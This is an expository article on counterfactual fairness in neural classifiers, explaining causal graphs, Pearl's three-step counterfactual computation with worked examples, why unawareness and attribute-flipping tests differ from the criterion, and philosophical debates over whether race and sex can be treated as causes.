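# Counterfactual fairness in neural classifiers: what a causal graph must specify before a decision can be tested for invariance

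## What the criterion requires and how a counterfactual is computed

An automated decision about a person is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision had their race, sex or other protected attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) named this criterion and defined it mathematically in *Counterfactual Fairness*, with uses such as insurance, lending, hiring and predictive policing in mind. Researchers now also apply it to neural classifiers, networks of adjustable numerical weights that learn from examples to sort inputs such as loan files, photographs or paragraphs of text into classes.

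Counterfactual fairness compares one person with a hypothetical version of the same person who has a different protected attribute, such as sex. Many other fairness measures compare groups, for instance the shares of men and women whom a bank approves. Because nobody can observe the hypothetical version, its income, exam scores or face must come from a model of how the attribute affects those things. Most of the difficulty in running the test comes from that model.

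### Graphs and equations

The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex that must not affect the decision, in the sense being tested. Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given and hold that race and sex can be causes, which some scholars dispute. X stands for the person's other features, Y for the true outcome (such as whether a borrower repays) and Ŷ for the classifier's decision. Ŷ is f(X), or f(X, A) if the classifier also takes A as an input.

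A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives a small graph for a recidivism score, a number that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Race is the protected attribute. The defendant's prior criminal record is a mediator, meaning that race affects it and it affects the score. Birthplace is a confounder, a common cause of race and the score. If the defendant's race had been different, the prior record might have been different too, but the birthplace would have been the same because no arrow runs from race to birthplace.

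Confounders can make two variables move together when neither affects the other, or exaggerate a real effect. In an example from *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2026), motivated people are more likely to enrol in a job-training programme and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Someone who only compared the employment of trainees and non-trainees would attribute some of the effect of motivation to the programme.

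Arrows give directions but no amounts. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, together with a probability distribution over the background variables, U. These are unobserved factors that no variable in the model causes, and they account for the differences between people whose observed causes are the same. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, offer a model with a single arrow, inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A tax authority's classifier estimates the probability of fraud from a person's income I, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and the equation for income is

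I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U.

Being local adds 0.2 to a person's income. Everything else that sets one person's income apart from another's sits in U.

### The definition

Write Ŷ(a, U) for the decision that results when the attribute has the value a and the background variables are U. Kusner and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a', U) = y | X = x, A = a)

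for every possible decision y and every other value a' that the attribute can take. The same must hold for every combination of x and a.

Both sides of the equation condition on the same evidence, the person's actual features and attribute, which determines what can be inferred about U. Only the value of the attribute inside Ŷ differs. The left side keeps the real value, while the right side sets it to a', which also changes any features that A affects. The formula does not measure accuracy, so a lender that refuses every applicant is counterfactually fair.

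In their supplement Kusner and colleagues also write down a stricter version:

P(Ŷ(a, U) = Ŷ(a', U) | X = x, A = a) = 1.

The strict test requires the two decisions to be equal with probability one, while the original requires only that they have the same distribution. Suppose a lender decides every application by a coin toss, with a fresh toss in the hypothetical world. The chance of approval is one half in both worlds, so the lender passes the original test. But the two decisions agree only half the time, so the lender fails the strict test. Kusner and colleagues prefer the original, in part because they doubt that an independent source of noise is unfair.

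For most trained classifiers, the two versions of the criterion are equivalent. A network that always returns the same output for the same input gives the actual person a single decision. If the counterfactual decision has the same distribution, it must equal that decision with probability one, which is the strict condition. The two versions differ when the output itself is random, as when a language model samples its answer.

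### Three steps, with numbers

Kusner and colleagues compute counterfactuals using Judea Pearl's three-step procedure of abduction, action and prediction. Valério and colleagues work through it for Bob, a local with an income of 0.9 and a fraud probability of 0.2 according to the classifier.

Abduction means inferring the background variables from what is known about the person. Bob's income is 0.9, and the model gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for his nationality before U is added, so U = 0.2. The action step replaces the equation that determines nationality with the constant N = 0 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Prediction then recomputes the variables downstream of the change, giving I = 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. Bob's counterfactual input, x', describes an immigrant with an income of 0.7. The classifier is fair to Bob if it also gives x' a fraud probability of about 0.2. If it gives 0.5,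 it is unfair to him, even if nationality is not one of its inputs.

The abduction step keeps the counterfactual specific to Bob. He earns 0.2 more than the model predicts for a local, so his counterfactual income is 0.2 more than the model predicts for an immigrant. Replacing him with the average immigrant, whose income is 0.5, would discard this individual difference.

The answer also depends on the coefficient. If the equation were I = 0.5 + 0.3N + U, the same income of 0.9 would imply U = 0.1 and a counterfactual income of 0.6. Bob's record fits both equations, and even a large dataset may not be enough to choose between rival models.

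The evidence does not always determine a single value of U. In a law school admissions example, Kusner and colleagues assume that a student's race, sex and unobserved knowledge all affect their college grades and entrance exam score. Grades and scores are noisy signs of knowledge, so abduction yields a probability distribution over how much the student knows. The counterfactual grades and score then have a distribution, as does the decision, which is why the definition compares distributions. Valério and colleagues use only single-valued counterfactuals so that any uncertainty left in their results comes from the choice of graph.

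### Why removing race from the inputs is not enough

Withholding race from a classifier is the obvious way to try to stop it from depending on race, and researchers call this fairness through unawareness. It restricts only the inputs, whereas counterfactual fairness is a condition on what happens to the decision. A classifier can meet one condition and fail the other, as Kusner and colleagues show with an example about car insurance.

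An insurer wants to predict each driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressive driving, U, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also gives drivers a taste for red cars. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars for reasons that have nothing to do with aggression, and they have no more accidents than anyone else. Let X be a score for how red the car is. The linear version of the model is

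X = αA + βU and Y = γU,

with A and U independent and no coefficient equal to zero.

Suppose the insurer regresses accidents on colour alone. Least squares predicts λX, where λ = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = βγv_U/(α²v_A + β²v_U), and v_A and v_U are the variances of A and U. The coefficient λ is nonzero because red cars are associated with accidents. Since λX = λ(αA + βU), changing a driver's race from a to a' while holding their aggressiveness fixed changes the prediction by λα(a' − a). The insurer therefore charges for race even though it never uses race as an input.

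Now let the insurer regress on colour and race together. The equation for X can be turned round to give U = (X − αA)/β, and therefore

Y = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A.

The regression finds exactly these two coefficients. Substituting αA + βU for X gives the prediction γαA/β + γU − αγA/β. The race terms cancel, so the prediction is γU. The regression's race term subtracts the part of the car's redness that comes from race, leaving the part that comes from aggression. The regression is therefore counterfactually fair when it uses race, but not when it ignores it.

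Kusner and colleagues' next example shows that adding race to the inputs does not always make a predictor counterfactually fair. A city predicts arrests from where people live. Segregated housing makes neighbourhood (X) depend on race (A), and heavier policing makes arrests (Y) depend on neighbourhood, so Y = γU + θX. A regression on X and A reproduces this Y, including a term θαA that nothing cancels, so the prediction still depends on race and fails the criterion. In these linear models, adding race to the inputs helps only if the true outcome does not depend on race, directly or indirectly.

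They also tested unawareness by predicting first-year grades from records of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that their model, which treats knowledge as an unobserved variable, was true. They fitted it, sampled students from it with their actual and with altered race or sex, and compared the predictions. When race changed, the predictions of a predictor that used every feature changed. Those of a predictor that left out race and sex also changed, because race affected the college grades and exam scores it used, but they changed less. Neither predictor's output changed much when sex changed, which they attribute to the fitted model's very weak link from sex to grades and scores. These results depend on the fitted model as well as the predictors.

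Kusner and colleagues prove that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that no chain of arrows from A reaches, since these are the same in both worlds. Discarding only A, an approach known as unawareness, does not achieve this. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects to a paper by Rosenblatt and Witter that replaced Kusner and colleagues' rule with unawareness and attributed unawareness to their 2017 article, which Silva co-authored. Silva considers the two approaches diametrically opposed.

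### Why flipping the race field is a different test

Another shortcut keeps A among the inputs and changes only that field. It is popular and is often also called counterfactual fairness. Google's *Fairness* course for developers defines counterfactual fairness as equal predictions for two examples that are identical except for the sensitive attribute. *CAFP* (2026), a method for adjusting a model's outputs after training, likewise varies A with the other features fixed, and acknowledges that this formulation leaves out the causal role of U. In *The Matrix Reloaded*, Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues (2024) call this change "naive" and treat it as an approximate measure of the attribute's direct importance.

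The insurance example shows how much the two tests can differ. Let α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 10, let U have mean 0 and variance 1, and let half of all drivers have A = 1 and half A = 0. The regression on colour alone is 5X − 5, and the regression on both colour and A is 10X − 20A. Both predict accident rates relative to the average. A driver with A = 1 and U = 0.5 has a car with a redness of 2.5. With A = 0, the same driver would have chosen a car with a redness of 0.5.

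| Predictor | Actual driver | Race field flipped, colour kept | Race changed, colour recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on colour alone | 7.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Regression on colour and race | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The flip test passes the predictor that charges people for their race and fails the one that does not. The first predictor never receives A as an input, so changing A alone cannot change its output, whatever information its other inputs carry about A.

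The prediction of 25 is correct for a different driver, one with A = 0 who likes red cars this much purely out of aggression (U = 2.5). If X stays fixed while A changes, U has to change too, so the comparison is no longer within one person. The same happens when an auditor pairs two real applicants who share all their recorded features but differ in race. Kusner and colleagues note in their supplement that comparing people with the same X will generally show a difference even for a counterfactually fair predictor.

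Whether that makes the flip a bad test depends on its purpose. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) uses the example of Clara, a researcher whose university refuses her tenure because she has published only 12 papers. Mike also has 12 papers and was also refused, so if he is the right comparison, Clara has no case. But motherhood reduces how much women in academia publish, and if the reduction is about six papers, the comparable man is Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure. Lawyers and statisticians usually choose someone like Mike, with all else equal, while the comparison with Vincent adjusts for the effect of motherhood. Alvarez and Ruggieri do not claim that either comparison is wrong, and they allow that the first is useful for uncovering direct discrimination, where the decision-maker uses the attribute itself. The flip is a fair test for that purpose, but a clean result doesn't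 rule out discrimination through the other features, which is how a classifier without access to race would discriminate.

### Averages can hide individual harm

If the trouble is that counterfactuals need so much modelling, one might settle for something weaker and ask only about averages. Causal theory has a notation for this, do(A = a), which means that somebody sets A to a from outside. Setting differs from observing. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use the example of a lawn sprinkler: to find that it ran for ten minutes is a clue to the season, while to switch it on for ten minutes is no clue at all, because the season had no say in it. A fairness criterion built on averages would be

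P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a')),

so that the share of people who get a favourable decision would be the same if everyone had the one value of the attribute as if everyone had the other.

Kusner and colleagues reject this criterion as too weak because it compares only averages. In a group of a hundred applicants, fifty might get the loan only if they were men and the other fifty only if they were women. Fifty would then get it whether all the applicants were men or all were women, yet every decision would depend on sex. Kusner and colleagues note that the objection that such effects don't balance out so neatly in practice is itself a claim about what would have happened to individuals.

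Average and counterfactual effects can also differ outside fairness. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which you win $10,000 if you predict a coin toss. You guess heads and lose. Heads and tails gave you the same chance of winning, so the average effect of choosing one over the other is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. They add that counterfactual quantities generally need stronger assumptions than average ones, often assumptions that no data can test. A person who complains about a decision also already knows the outcome, which is why the 2017 definition conditions on that person's own x and a, even though this requires the extra assumptions.

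### What an auditor knows exactly

Although the auditor has to do all this modelling, being able to run the trained classifier is a large advantage. To work out whether a bank manager would have approved Clara's mortgage had she been a man, somebody would need a theory of how the manager decides. With a network, once the auditor has x', the counterfactual decision is f(x'), or f(x', a') if the attribute is an input, and it takes a moment to compute. The auditor can do this even if the weights are impossible to interpret, since all the causal assumptions go into constructing x'.

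An audit also does not need a model of the true outcome Y, because the definition involves only the attribute, the features, the background variables and the decision. Training a fair classifier does require a target, and the training procedure of Kusner and colleagues minimises the error in predicting Y. An auditor of a loan model does not have to explain why people default, unless an earlier default is one of the inputs, in which case it is part of X and needs an equation like any other feature. Pinto and colleagues point out that the test can therefore be applied to a system already in use, before anyone knows how its decisions turned out. However, it cannot show whether the decisions that changed had been right or wrong.

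Pinto and colleagues summarise many individual comparisons with three rates. The switch rate is the share of people whose decision changes when the counterfactual input replaces the actual one. The other two are the share of unfavourable decisions that become favourable and the share of favourable decisions that become unfavourable. Suppose a lender has refused 120 women and approved 80. With their counterfactual inputs as men, 30 of the refused women would be approved and 4 of the approved women would be refused. The switch rate is 34 out of 200, or 17 per cent. Of the unfavourable decisions, 25 per cent become favourable (30 of 120), while 5 per cent of the favourable ones become unfavourable (4 of 80), so being women mostly counts against these applicants. Pinto and colleagues name the two directions after positive and negative predictions. These names need some care because a positive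 prediction can be unfavourable, as it is for Bob, where it is an accusation of fraud.

Counting only the decisions that switch misses changes in score that don't cross the threshold. If the threshold is 50 per cent, a fall from 90 to 55 per cent counts as no change, so Pinto and colleagues recommend comparing the scores as well.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, measured switch rates on photographs of faces that they had edited to alter the apparent sex. An ordinary network trained to detect blond hair changed its answer for 10.26 per cent of the pictures, and one trained to detect smiles did so for 18.06 per cent. The networks' answers are exact, but how well the rates measure counterfactual fairness depends on whether each edited photograph is a good x', meaning that it shows how the same person would have looked if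 their sex were different.

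## Deciding what a change of the protected attribute means

When Bob the local became Bob the immigrant, only N changed in the model, from 1 to 0. The equation doesn't specify whether this other Bob grew up abroad, arrived last year or merely has a surname that looks foreign to a tax official. An auditor has to decide, because each possibility leaves different parts of Bob's life unchanged. Before drawing any arrow out of A, the auditor needs to specify exactly what would be different about the person if A changed, and when that difference would begin.

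### Birth, perception and paperwork

Suppose a law school's classifier rejects a Black applicant, and she claims it would have admitted her had she been white. If she means white from birth, anything race affects after birth can differ too, including the neighbourhood she grew up in, her schools, her grades and perhaps her name. The law school model of Kusner and colleagues needs a reading like this because it has arrows from race to college grades and exam scores, which take years to form.

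The legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, shows how much a change of race involves. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, who is Black, puts on white make-up to find out how people in New York treat white men. Murphy's education, speech and humour all developed while he lived as a Black man. To sensibly suppose that he had been white at 23, we must also suppose that much of his earlier life had gone differently. An auditor can avoid this problem by setting the change at birth, but then needs equations for everything that follows.

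A change at birth may also mean that the person never applies. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, set the law school example in the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education. Most of the men who went to college then would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have no college grades. The auditor therefore has no counterfactual input to give the classifier for these men, and has to specify how the test treats them.

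The applicant may instead mean that she would have been admitted if the decision-maker had thought she was white. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this version in 2011, and Kohler-Hausmann examines it at length. The change happens when the decision-maker learns the applicant's race. Her grades were set before then, so they stay the same, while anything the decision-maker writes down afterwards can change.

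The moment of the change matters, as Kohler-Hausmann shows with a federal case against a sheriff's office in North Carolina. A government expert used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected a driver's chances of a warning, a citation or an arrest. The judge complained that the expert had not adjusted for differences such as how drivers behaved towards the officer. But officers observe that behaviour after they have seen the driver, and an officer who has already treated a driver unfairly may record the driver's behaviour in a way that justifies the treatment. Adjusting for recorded behaviour could therefore remove from the estimate some of the discrimination the expert was trying to measure.

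Greiner and Rubin admit that their version requires a willingness to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". An auditor testing a classifier must also settle what counts as the decider. If one input is a rating from an interviewer who met the applicant, that rating can change with the protected attribute when the interviewer counts as part of the decider, but it stays fixed when the decider is the classifier alone.

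Finally, the applicant may mean only that a different entry in the race field, with every other feature fixed, would have got her in. This is the flip test. Even this test, which seems to need no theory of the attribute, can leave the content of A in doubt. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, discuss *Bostock*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case about a man fired for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would have lost it too. Flipping the sex field in an employer's database gives the majority's comparison if the other field is the partner's sex, and the dissenters' if it is sexual orientation. Whoever designed the database has therefore chosen between the two comparisons, probably without meaning to.

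These choices can reverse the result of a fairness test. Suppose the law school's classifier admits anyone whose college grade and interview rating, each out of ten, add up to at least 14, and does not receive race as an input. The applicant has a grade of 7 and a rating of 6. According to the auditor's model, worse schools lowered her grade by one point, and the interviewer's prejudice lowered her rating by half a point.

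| What changes | Grade | Rating | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the form | 7 | 6 | 13 | Refused |
| Race as the interviewer perceives it | 7 | 6.5 | 13.5 | Refused |
| Race from birth | 8 | 6.5 | 14.5 | Admitted |

The classifier is the same in every row. It is unfair to her only if the test counts what happened at school.

### Why the causes of the attribute need protection too

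A classifier passes if it uses only variables that no chain of arrows from A reaches. These include the causes of A, which leaves a loophole. A mother's race, for example, is a cause of her child's race. Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score of 600, plus 50 if the applicant's mother is white. Changing the applicant's race doesn't change the mother's, so the score stays the same and the lender passes. But most people share their mother's race, so in practice the lender is scoring people by race.

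Kusner and colleagues, who raise the example of the mother's race, attribute the problem to the list of protected attributes rather than the definition. If race is on the list and the mother's race is one of its causes in the graph, the mother's race should be on the list too, a condition they call ancestral closure. The auditor must then also ask what the score would have been if the mother's race had been different, and the lender fails by 50 points. Fawkes and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the protected attributes must have no observed causes outside the list and no unobserved cause that they share with another variable. Most of the fairness graphs they found in the literature assume this.

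The earlier recidivism graph breaks the closure rule because it has arrows from birthplace to both race and the score. Closure would make birthplace a protected attribute, so the score would have to stay the same if the defendant had been born somewhere else. Without closure, the score can use birthplace no matter how closely birthplace correlates with race. An auditor who considers birthplace a legitimate input has to defend that view openly, because the test does not check whether it is legitimate.

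The loophole is wider if A stands for perceived race. Surnames, faces and accents affect which race a decision-maker perceives, so they are causes of A. A classifier that gives lower scores to certain surnames would pass a test that changed the perception and left the surname alone. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, whom Kohler-Hausmann quotes, point out that experimenters control the signals of race they send but not what the recipient perceives. It is therefore better to change the signal, which for a classifier means altering the surname.

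### The objection that race cannot change on its own

All these graphs treat race and a person's schooling as separate things. Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu think this is a mistake. Kohler-Hausmann argues that even an imaginary experimenter could not change a person's race without changing something else. Their objection differs from the older one that no experimenter can change a person's race, which statisticians condensed into the slogan "no causation without manipulation". *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, a paper about causes that nobody can manipulate, calls that slogan a dogma, and Kohler-Hausmann agrees that practical obstacles are irrelevant.

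The argument depends on the difference between causing something and being part of what it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock and the window exist independently. August is part of what people in the northern hemisphere mean by summer, not a cause of it. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) consider a graph with arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and the infallibility of the Pope. The rules of causal graphs would let a researcher replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service and leave the rest of the graph alone, as if "Catholic" would still mean the same thing, even though these beliefs and practices are what Catholicism consists of.

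Applied to race or sex, the argument goes like this:

1. To compute a counterfactual, a structural causal model replaces the equation for one variable and keeps all the others. This is legitimate only if each equation describes a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same, a property called modularity.
2. Modularity requires A and the features it points to to be distinct things, so that each could be what it is without the other.
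3. Race and sex are social categories. Belonging to one consists partly in social facts, such as where people like you tend to live, what work others expect you to do and how they treat you.
4. Some of the features that researchers draw as effects of A are therefore parts of A.
5. So no intervention changes A while leaving the mechanisms behind those features intact, and the counterfactual that the model computes does not correspond to anything.

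Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, a standard example in causal inference. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into, and it disappeared within departments. The usual graph has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so "male" and "female" would mean something else in a world without it.

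They also argue for step 3. Suppose an admissions officer dislikes attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be discrimination in the sense that concerns the law, since nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting people for their sex would be no worse. On this view, a model that removes the social pattern from the attribute also removes the reason for protecting it.

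Most of these examples involve changing something other than A, such as the day of worship or the choice of department. The basic test of counterfactual fairness changes only A and lets everything downstream change accordingly, so it never requires imagining a woman with a man's pattern of applications. The objection is more damaging to tests that block some of the paths out of A, but it also applies to the basic test, because an equation such as X = αA + βU assumes that A and X are distinct. If X is part of what A consists of, α does not measure only the effect of A on X.

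Step 3 is also open to dispute. Mossé and colleagues distinguish a "thin" view, on which a person's race consists of ancestry and appearance, from a "thick" view that adds social facts such as housing and employment. Both views hold that race is socially constructed, but only the thick view counts schooling as part of a person's race. An auditor who holds the thin view can therefore keep the arrow from race to grades. The audit should state that view because it is a substantive position about what race is.

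Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by going through theories of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is nothing to change. Constructivists regard race as a product of history and power, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that race in this sense cannot be switched within one person. That leaves biological essentialism, which they consider scientifically outdated. They misstate the criterion, though, describing it as keeping everything else about the person the same. Their version of the formula also conditions on A = a on one side and A = a' on the other, which would compare different people. They still ask modellers useful questions, including which theory of the category they have adopted, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning the category into a variable.

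Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies, in which researchers send employers or car dealers matched applicants of different races, can produce evidence of discrimination. In her view, they do so because their design reflects a moral judgement that people with these credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race, not because they isolate the effect of race. An auditor who agrees with her can still feed a classifier the same matched pairs and report differences in its outputs, provided the report defends the choice of what to match.

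### What the defenders reply

Several of the main replies predate the objection. Kusner and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the variables for race and sex are translations of complex events, and that changing one is shorthand for many more specific changes. Each of these might be possible on its own even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, replacing the name on a job application changes what they call "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people disagree about what race is, and therefore about what perceiving it involves. An auditor can still use the reply by listing the specific changes and testing them separately or together. The law school model includes only a coefficient for race and doesn't list these changes.

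In their 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*, Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour argued that race and sex can be causes even though nobody can assign them in an experiment. If they are right, an auditor may ask what would have happened if a person had been born a different race or sex, provided the model's equations can answer that question. But their argument responds to the slogan "no causation without manipulation" and does not show that race is separate from the features the graph shows as its effects.

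In their 2016 reply, Sen and Wasow give up the idea of changing race as a whole. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a composite of elements that include a person's name, neighbourhood and dialect, and advise researchers to vary one element that matters to their question. An auditor can do this easily, and the result is a finding about that element. Kohler-Hausmann objects that removing one element may change the bundle's properties, because they depend on how its parts fit together.

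An experiment can change the social associations it is meant to test, but this is less of a concern for a classifier than for a society. Mossé and colleagues give the example of an experiment that sends out so many applications from people called Jamal that employers in the city come to associate the name with race differently. Small experiments are unlikely to do this, and an auditor who queries a copy of a trained network changes neither the city nor the network's weights. However, querying the network cannot establish which components of the protected attribute would have changed together in a real person's life.

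Mossé and colleagues also offer the most developed recent reply. They accept that race may consist partly of names and schooling, but argue that it can still be a cause. They compare it to the colour of an object in an experiment where a bird has been trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, "because it is crimson" and "because it is red" are both correct explanations. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its shade, so colour and shade cannot be variables in the same causal model. They can belong to separate models, a coarse one for colour and a fine one for shade, linked by a rule called an alignment that assigns each shade to a colour. The coarse model is sound if changing the shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. Likewise, race belongs in a coarse model and its constituents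 in a fine one, and modularity has to hold only within each model.

This answers the claim that race can have no effects, but it leaves the auditor with more than one counterfactual. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV changes the applicant's most likely race, and so does changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, but the two edits may affect an employer differently. Before calling either effect the effect of race, Mossé and colleagues require that different constituents of race have approximately the same effect, and that there be an argument that the people being compared deserve similar treatment. An auditor can check the first requirement in a classifier by making each edit and comparing the changes in the output. If the changes differ widely, the auditor should report them separately, because no single number describes how race affects the classifier's output.

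The framework is less useful for the individual test. If grades are part of race, the fine model must specify which grades this particular applicant would have had. The alignment cannot determine them, since people of any race have many different grades. An auditor who wants a counterfactual like Bob's, with one definite x' for one person, still has to find an equation for it.

Using perceived race instead does not avoid the dispute either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what a prosecutor perceives on learning that a suspect is Black. Researchers often adjust for criminal record and socioeconomic status so that only race differs between cases. If perceiving race includes forming beliefs about those things, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it does, adjusting for them removes part of the effect. Researchers may still have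 good reason to adjust, for instance because people with equal records ought to get equal treatment. But that is a judgement about fairness. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend both that judgement and their account of what perceiving race involves before calling the result a measure of discrimination.

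## Sorting features into effects of the attribute, other correlates and permitted effects

Once an auditor has defined what it means to change the protected attribute, A, they must decide whether A affects each input to the classifier. An input that A affects may have a different value in the counterfactual input x', while an input that A doesn't affect keeps its actual value. Even a strong correlation with A doesn't show that A affects an input, because a confounder can produce the correlation.

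Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 65 on an entrance test. Its applicants belong to two religious groups, with average scores of 70 and 60. Nadia, who belongs to the lower-scoring group, scores 62, and the college turns her down.

If religion causes the whole gap, and lowers every score in her group by ten points, Nadia would have scored 72 in the other group, so her x' is 72 and the college admits her. But religion may have no effect on scores. Members of the higher-scoring group may instead be more likely to have grown up in the north of the country, where the schools are better. Region is then a confounder that affects both religion and scores. Nadia would still have grown up where she did, so her x' is 62 and the college still turns her down.

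Religion may cause only some of the ten points. If it causes c of them, x' = 62 + c, and the decision switches once c reaches 3. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know c exactly, provided the plausible values are all below 3 or all at least 3. This threshold differs between applicants. For someone in Nadia's group with a score of 56, c would have to reach 9, so the switch rate across all applicants also depends on c.

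If the college knows where its applicants grew up, and region is the only confounder, the auditor can estimate c by comparing the groups within each region. Suppose 75 per cent of the higher-scoring group and 25 per cent of the other grew up in the north, and growing up there adds 14 points. The difference in region then accounts for 0.5 × 14 = 7 of the ten points. The other 3 are the gap within each region, where the groups average 73.5 and 70.5 in the north and 59.5 and 56.5 in the south. With c = 3, Nadia's counterfactual score is exactly 65 and she gets in. The estimate would be wrong if some unrecorded factor also affected both religion and scores.

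Region is a cause of A in this graph, so an auditor who follows Kusner and colleagues' ancestral closure rule would also protect region and compute Nadia's score for a different region. If she had grown up in the south, that change alone would bring her score to 76.

### A template that fits any data

In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) offer a template for this sorting, the standard fairness model, which divides features into confounders and mediators. Confounders affect the attribute A, the mediators and the decision. A affects the mediators and the decision, and the mediators affect the decision. This sorting takes less work than drawing a full graph. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023), for example, presents a method that requires users to identify which features are mediators but not to specify how the mediators affect one another.

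Zhang and Bareinboim point out that the template implies no independences between variables, so it can fit any dataset. This makes it widely usable, but an auditor who puts a feature in the wrong group can't discover the mistake from the fit. (Graphs that leave out some of the possible arrows do have testable implications, and data can sometimes help to choose between them.) The auditor has to sort the features using other knowledge, and the order of events is often the most reliable part of it, because nothing that was already fixed when the change in A begins can be an effect of that change.

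If the auditor mistakes a mediator for a confounder, its value stays fixed when it should change, and the audit can miss an unfair decision. The reverse mistake changes a value that should stay fixed, so the audit can report a switch in the decision that would never have happened. Nadia's case could illustrate either mistake, depending on whether the correct x' is 72 or 62.

### Why functions of non-descendants pass

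Kusner and colleagues give a short proof that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of the attribute A, the variables that no chain of arrows from A reaches.

Let W be a non-descendant of A, and fix the background variables at some value u. The model computes W from its direct causes, those from their own direct causes, and so on back to u. This calculation never uses A, because otherwise a chain of arrows would run from A to W. The action step replaces only the equation for A, so W(a, u) = W(a', u). This holds for every u, so it still holds when abduction yields only a distribution over u. A classifier g(W) therefore produces the same output in both worlds, whether g is a simple rule or a deep network.

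The background variables are also non-descendants of the attribute, since nothing in the model causes them. A classifier that could use them directly would pass the test for the same reason.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The insurance regression on colour and race passed even though it used a feature that race affects, because the two race terms cancelled. The proof also assumes that the graph is correct. If the college used region to predict success, its predictions would pass a test on religion under the graph above, but not under a graph in which people's religion affects where they live.

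### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a predictor from variables that A doesn't affect. Level 1 uses only recorded features that don't descend from A, so the modeller has to know which features come after A in the graph but needs no equations. Level 2 adds unobserved causes of the features, such as a student's knowledge, and estimates them from the features. Level 3 uses an additive noise model, which treats each variable as a function of its direct causes plus an error term, and takes the error terms as the predictor's inputs. Each level requires stronger assumptions than the one before and lets the predictor use more information.

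"Counterfactual Fairness" (2017) illustrates the levels by predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 law students, using records from a survey of 163 American law schools. Level 1 is unusable because the paper assumes that race and sex affect both college grades and entrance exam scores, which leaves no recorded feature to use. The Level 2 predictor, Fair K, uses only an estimate of each student's knowledge. The Level 3 predictor, Fair Add, uses what remains of college grades and exam scores after subtracting the values predicted from race and sex. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on the fifth of the students kept for testing.

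| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, exam scores, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, exam scores | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Remainders of grades and exam scores | 0.918 |

Fair Add's error is about 5 per cent higher than the full predictor's, and Fair K's is about 6 per cent higher. Some of this loss of accuracy is intended, because Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex also affected first-year grades, and a predictor that removes those effects should fit the actual grades less closely. The errors don't show which causal model is right, so Fair Add's lower error is not evidence for its stronger assumptions.

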